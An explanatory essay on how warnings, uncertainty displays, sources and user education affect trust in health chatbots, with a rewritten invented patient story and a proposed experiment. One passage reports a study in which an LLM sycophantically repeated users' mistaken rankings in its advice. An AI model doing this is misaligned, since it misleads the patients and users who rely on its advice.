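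## Designing a correction for coverage of LLM health tools

News stories are one place to correct a mistaken impression of a health chatbot. Developers can also attach a warning to every answer, and schools or health services can teach people how chatbots go wrong. Researchers have tested both warnings and teaching with LLMs, and their results suggest what a corrected news story should include.

A successful warning leads people to reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. If they reject more of both, the warning has made them more suspicious but no better at judging answers.

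### Disclaimers

Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from chatbots' answers, at least under a strict definition. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models from five companies, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said that the model was not a qualified medical adviser. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, their only model from 2022, and in an average of 0.97% of answers from four models from 2025. Even in 2022, disclaimers varied widely by topic, appearing in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines.

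They report a similar fall for questions about medical images, to 1.05% in 2025, but that figure doesn't match their other results. One of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers in 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays, and a simple average of all four models' rates is about 10%.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, although such advice may protect patients more. They also used the developers' programming interfaces, so their count excludes the "AI can make mistakes" notice beneath the chat window in apps such as ChatGPT. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, cite studies that found far more disclaimers, in about 70% to 100% of chatbots' health answers. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* reports that disclaimers were frequent but inconsistent across chatbots. There is no single current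 figure for how often chatbots warn their users.

The disappearance of disclaimers may matter less than it seems, because disclaimers have little consistent effect. Denecke and Gabarron asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about complaints such as chest pain and rashes. Almost nine in ten would have sought a second opinion after a wrong answer about heartburn with a disclaimer, but about as many would have after a wrong answer about a rash without one. People also tended to find the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative. The researchers did not vary the disclaimers independently of the advice, so they could not isolate the effect of either.

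*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with an LLM's help. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a permanent disclaimer reduced reliance on wrong answers in some versions of the task, as did highlighting uncertain words or implying the answer instead of stating it. But these changes generally didn't make people better at choosing which answers to trust, and some participants became more confident after choosing badly. Stronger warnings may not help either. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports that urging people to be sceptical of faulty AI advice tended to make them worse at classifying shapes.

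### Uncertainty, sources and accuracy labels

A chatbot could instead show how uncertain each answer is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 American graduates, who each answered eight difficult medical questions. They saw an LLM's answers, half of which were wrong, and could check them by following links or searching the web.

| Uncertainty display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
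|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the LLM more, by about six percentage points whether it was right or wrong. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no scores. The scores came from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and LLMs often express high confidence in wrong answers, so more accurate scores might have worked better.

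Sources can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with an LLM. When they were wrong and the LLM was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% otherwise. When they were right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their own answer 35% of the time if they thought a source supported the LLM, and 92% otherwise. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have approved of a source because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, patients who glance at a list of links are unlikely to spot wrong answers better than physicians do.

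An accuracy label would show people how often a chatbot is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends plain summaries of expected performance, because few people know what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for them. None of the health experiments described here tested such a label. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of earlier AI systems in which accuracy information could increase reliance. That would be an improvement for people who had relied on a system too little, but a label can't show anyone which answers are wrong.

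### Teaching people how LLMs generate text

Zhou and colleagues want public discussion to cover how LLMs generate text and why this leads to errors. They doubt that telling people they are dealing with an AI, as the EU's AI Act requires, is enough. They also criticise the word "hallucination", because an LLM has no senses to deceive and the metaphor doesn't explain the error. They call for experiments to find out what information helps.

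Jiawei Zhou has since run such an experiment with a partly different team. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The other four read a series of cards about the risks of LLMs, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. The cards described either general or health-specific risks, and half of these participants first read an explanation of how LLMs work. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2.

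The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45), and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining how LLMs work had no significant additional effect on trust (d = −0.21, p = 0.07). The experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, so the explanation may still have had a small effect.

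Neither the cards nor the explanation made people more confident about when to use an LLM. In written comments, many participants said they would check important information, but few specified what or how. Some doubted the examples, and one wrote that the AI gave "substantially worse responses than any I have used".

Some evidence supports the idea behind the proposal. Among people who saw no cards, those who knew least about LLMs trusted them most, and the cards narrowed this gap. Zhou, Tu and colleagues call this a correction of misplaced trust, but they measured knowledge with only two questions. They also did not test whether anyone could tell right answers from wrong ones, and lower trust would be a mistake if the chatbot's answers warranted more.

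Chen and colleagues tested whether a video of under five minutes about how LLMs produce text changed people's reliance on them. They showed it to some of their 604 participants, then gave everyone eight factual questions with an LLM's answers. People who had watched it agreed with the LLM 75.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who had watched no video. The video did make them warier of answers that contradicted themselves, which they accepted 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, but a wrong medical answer can be consistent.

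Reading about the technology can even make people worse at judging its advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong, and followed 52.1% of the wrong ones. According to the University of Warwick's summary, the text did not significantly reduce this over-reliance and led students to reject more of the correct suggestions.

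Teaching people which questions to ask has produced better results. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) studied 592 Australian ChatGPT users without a university education. One group watched an animation of under four minutes about ChatGPT and the risks of asking it health questions. A second group saw the same content as images, and a control group saw advice on healthy eating. Everyone then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

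For riskier questions, such as whether a relative should take a particular drug, the average intention score was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. The animation's effect was about d = 0.7. For general questions, such as what gout is, all three groups averaged about 3.9. People had therefore become more selective, which none of the warnings achieved. But the lesson had told them which kinds of question to avoid, and Ayre and colleagues measured only intentions.

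Two 2026 studies of user education were also partly encouraging. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of an LLM in a science task. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that training users in AI and prompting made an LLM less likely to repeat their mistaken rankings, but their errors still got into its advice. The same may happen when patients suggest their own diagnosis to a chatbot.

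None of these experiments shows that explaining how LLMs generate text, by itself, helps people judge health answers. This isn't surprising, since knowing that an LLM predicts likely words gives people a reason to doubt all its answers, but no reason to doubt one more than another. A news story has room for only a few extra sentences, and they would probably be more useful if they described where the chatbot fails and how often.

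### Rewriting a success story

Consider an invented story about a patient whose chatbot spotted a disease that his doctor had missed:

> For eight months Daniel, 44, was exhausted, and his doctor blamed stress. Then he described his symptoms to a chatbot. Within seconds it suggested coeliac disease, and hospital tests confirmed it. "It found what my doctor missed," he says.

Every sentence in the story could be true, but its faults are omissions. The left-hand column of the table contains a new version, and the table gives the reason for each change. The chatbot "Medora 4" and all the figures are invented.

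| New story | Fault it repairs |
|---|---|
| For eight months Daniel, 44, was exhausted, and his doctor blamed stress. Then he described his symptoms to the chatbot Medora 4, which suggested coeliac disease. Hospital tests proved it right. | Readers could apply the result to any chatbot. |
| Few patients have Daniel's luck. In March 2026, 1,000 people with unexplained tiredness described their symptoms to Medora 4. It identified a disease that doctors had missed in 70 of them. | One case stands for all patients, and readers can't tell how old the evidence is. |
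| It overlooked such a disease in another 30, and wrongly suggested a disease to 270 people who had none. | The story omits harms. |
| In similar groups of 1,000, web searches identified 50 missed diseases and raised 360 false alarms. Second appointments with a doctor identified 75 and raised 90, after an average wait of three weeks. | The only comparison is with a doctor who made a mistake. |
| Medora's maker accepts no responsibility for wrong suggestions, and no regulator has approved it for diagnosis. | Readers see only the patient and his doctor, and don't learn who answers for errors. |

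Daniel stays in the story because his case is true and readers will remember it. General passages tend to get lost in retelling, so the new version introduces the figures by comparing other patients with him, in the hope that people will repeat the comparison along with his story. Nobody has tested whether they would.

Giving all the results as counts out of the same 1,000 people prevents a misleading impression that a percentage could easily create. Medora identified 70 of the 100 missed diseases, so its maker could truthfully advertise a 70% success rate. But of the 340 people to whom it suggested a disease, only 70, or about one in five, had one. For each patient like Daniel, almost four others had a false alarm, and a short video with room for only one extra sentence should include that fact.

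False alarms and missed diseases also differ in seriousness. A false alarm about coeliac disease may lead to a blood test and a week of worry, while false reassurance about cancer could be fatal. If the researchers recorded what happened to the 30 patients, the story should include it.

Naming the model matters because chatbots differ and companies replace them quickly. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed four chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. An undated story that repeated these figures today would mislead readers about newer models. The figures also don't show how typical Daniel's case was, because they cover general requests for advice, not missed diagnoses.

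The comparison with other options corrects a bias in how journalists choose such stories. A story about a missed diagnosis always includes a doctor who got it wrong, so the chatbot is bound to look better. The new version shows that a second appointment would find slightly more diseases with a third as many false alarms, but only after a wait. For someone who can't get an appointment at all, the relevant comparison is with web searches, and Medora does well against those.

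There is less evidence for the last change, because experiments have produced conflicting results on whether stories like Daniel's shift blame. Patients still benefit from knowing who is responsible if an answer harms them. In Zhou, Tu and colleagues' experiment, some participants blamed users for giving the chatbot too little context or too much personal information, while others thought the chatbot should have sent people to a doctor.

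The Association of Health Care Journalists suggests that journalists check their drafts for spin against the criteria of HealthNewsReview.org, a site that assessed medical news. For stories about chatbots, those criteria would need additions, such as which version was tested and when.

### When nobody has measured the error rate

Most real success stories won't come with figures as convenient as Medora's. Zhou, Tu and colleagues argue that no one can reliably say how often a request to a general-purpose chatbot leads to harm, because people can ask anything and the answers vary. Instead, they recommend showing people where harm is likely to arise. They are right that no single rate covers all uses, but researchers can still measure errors on a defined set of questions from a defined group of patients.

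Without such a test, journalists should write, "Nobody has measured how often Medora is right about patients like Daniel." This is more informative than "AI can make mistakes" because readers learn that Daniel's success is no evidence of a high success rate. Journalists should not substitute an exam score, which measures something else, or a word like "rarely", which suggests that somebody has counted the errors.

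Explaining how the reporter found Daniel would also help readers judge how typical he is. If the company's press office suggested him, it presumably chose a success story. If he answered a public appeal for people whose lives a chatbot had changed, patients who got useless answers had little reason to reply.

Readers also need specific advice, since a general caution leaves many people unsure what to check. Daniel's story could include advice for anyone with similar symptoms to ask a doctor for a coeliac blood test *before* giving up gluten, because the test can miss the disease in people who have stopped eating it.

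Reports of a small test with no errors also need careful wording. Suppose a reporter or company tries 50 questions and finds no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>, which is still 5% when *p* is about 6%. The test therefore can't rule out a dangerous error in roughly one answer in 17. As a rule of thumb, after *n* answers without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*.

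### A randomised test

The new version of Daniel's story changes so much at once that comparing it with the original would repeat the main weakness of the spin trials. An experiment with four articles could separate the effect of episodic form from the effect of information about harm.

| | No harm information | Harm information |
|---|---|---|
| **Episodic** | Daniel's illness and diagnosis | The same article, plus the numbers of overlooked diseases and false alarms |
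| **Thematic** | How patients with unexplained tiredness use the chatbot | The same article, plus the same numbers |

All four articles should report that the chatbot identified 70 missed diseases among 1,000 patients. Otherwise only the thematic articles would contain a success rate, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the thematic form or the number had influenced readers. The two articles that discuss harm should use identical sentences about it, and the other two should have neutral sentences of the same length instead. All four should have the same tone, and none should blame anyone for the missed diagnosis.

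The researchers would need to use a single version of a real chatbot and measure its errors beforehand. They would then randomly assign people to the articles and measure three kinds of outcome.

One outcome to measure is readers' estimate of the chatbot's error rate. Readers who have seen the number of false alarms could copy it, so the question should be about a different complaint, for example: "Out of 1,000 patients with stomach pain, how many would the chatbot wrongly tell that they had a disease?" The researchers could then check whether each article brought estimates closer to the measured figure. Asking again a week later would show whether the effect lasts.

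Researchers could measure blame by asking participants to read about a patient harmed by an LLM's wrong answer and divide 100 points of responsibility among the patient, the doctor, the developer and the regulator. Researchers should ask separately who ought to prevent such errors.

Measuring reliance requires observing what people do with advice. Participants would answer a series of health questions, see the chatbot's answers and then decide whether to change their own. As in the study of physicians, the researchers would calculate how often people switch to correct advice after answering wrongly, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. The physicians scored about 64% on the first measure and 65% on the second. A single measure of agreement would not distinguish an article that improves judgement from one that makes people reject all the chatbot's advice. Participants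 should receive the correct answers at the end, so that nobody leaves believing dangerous advice.

For a difference of *d* = 0.2, the exact version of the 16/*d*² rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Each main comparison uses all four articles (for example, both episodic articles against both thematic ones), so the experiment needs 784 people in total, or 196 per article. There are four outcomes, counting the two reliance scores separately, so the researchers should apply a stricter threshold of 1.25% to each. That raises the requirement to about 560 people on each side of a comparison.

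Editors would probably most like to know whether harm information works as well beside a patient's story as in a thematic report. This is harder to test because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. Detecting a gap of 0.2 between them takes 784 people per article, or 3,136 in all, even at the usual threshold. Zhou, Tu and colleagues excluded 7.4% of their recruits for failing an attention check, and at that rate the test would need about 3,400 recruits.
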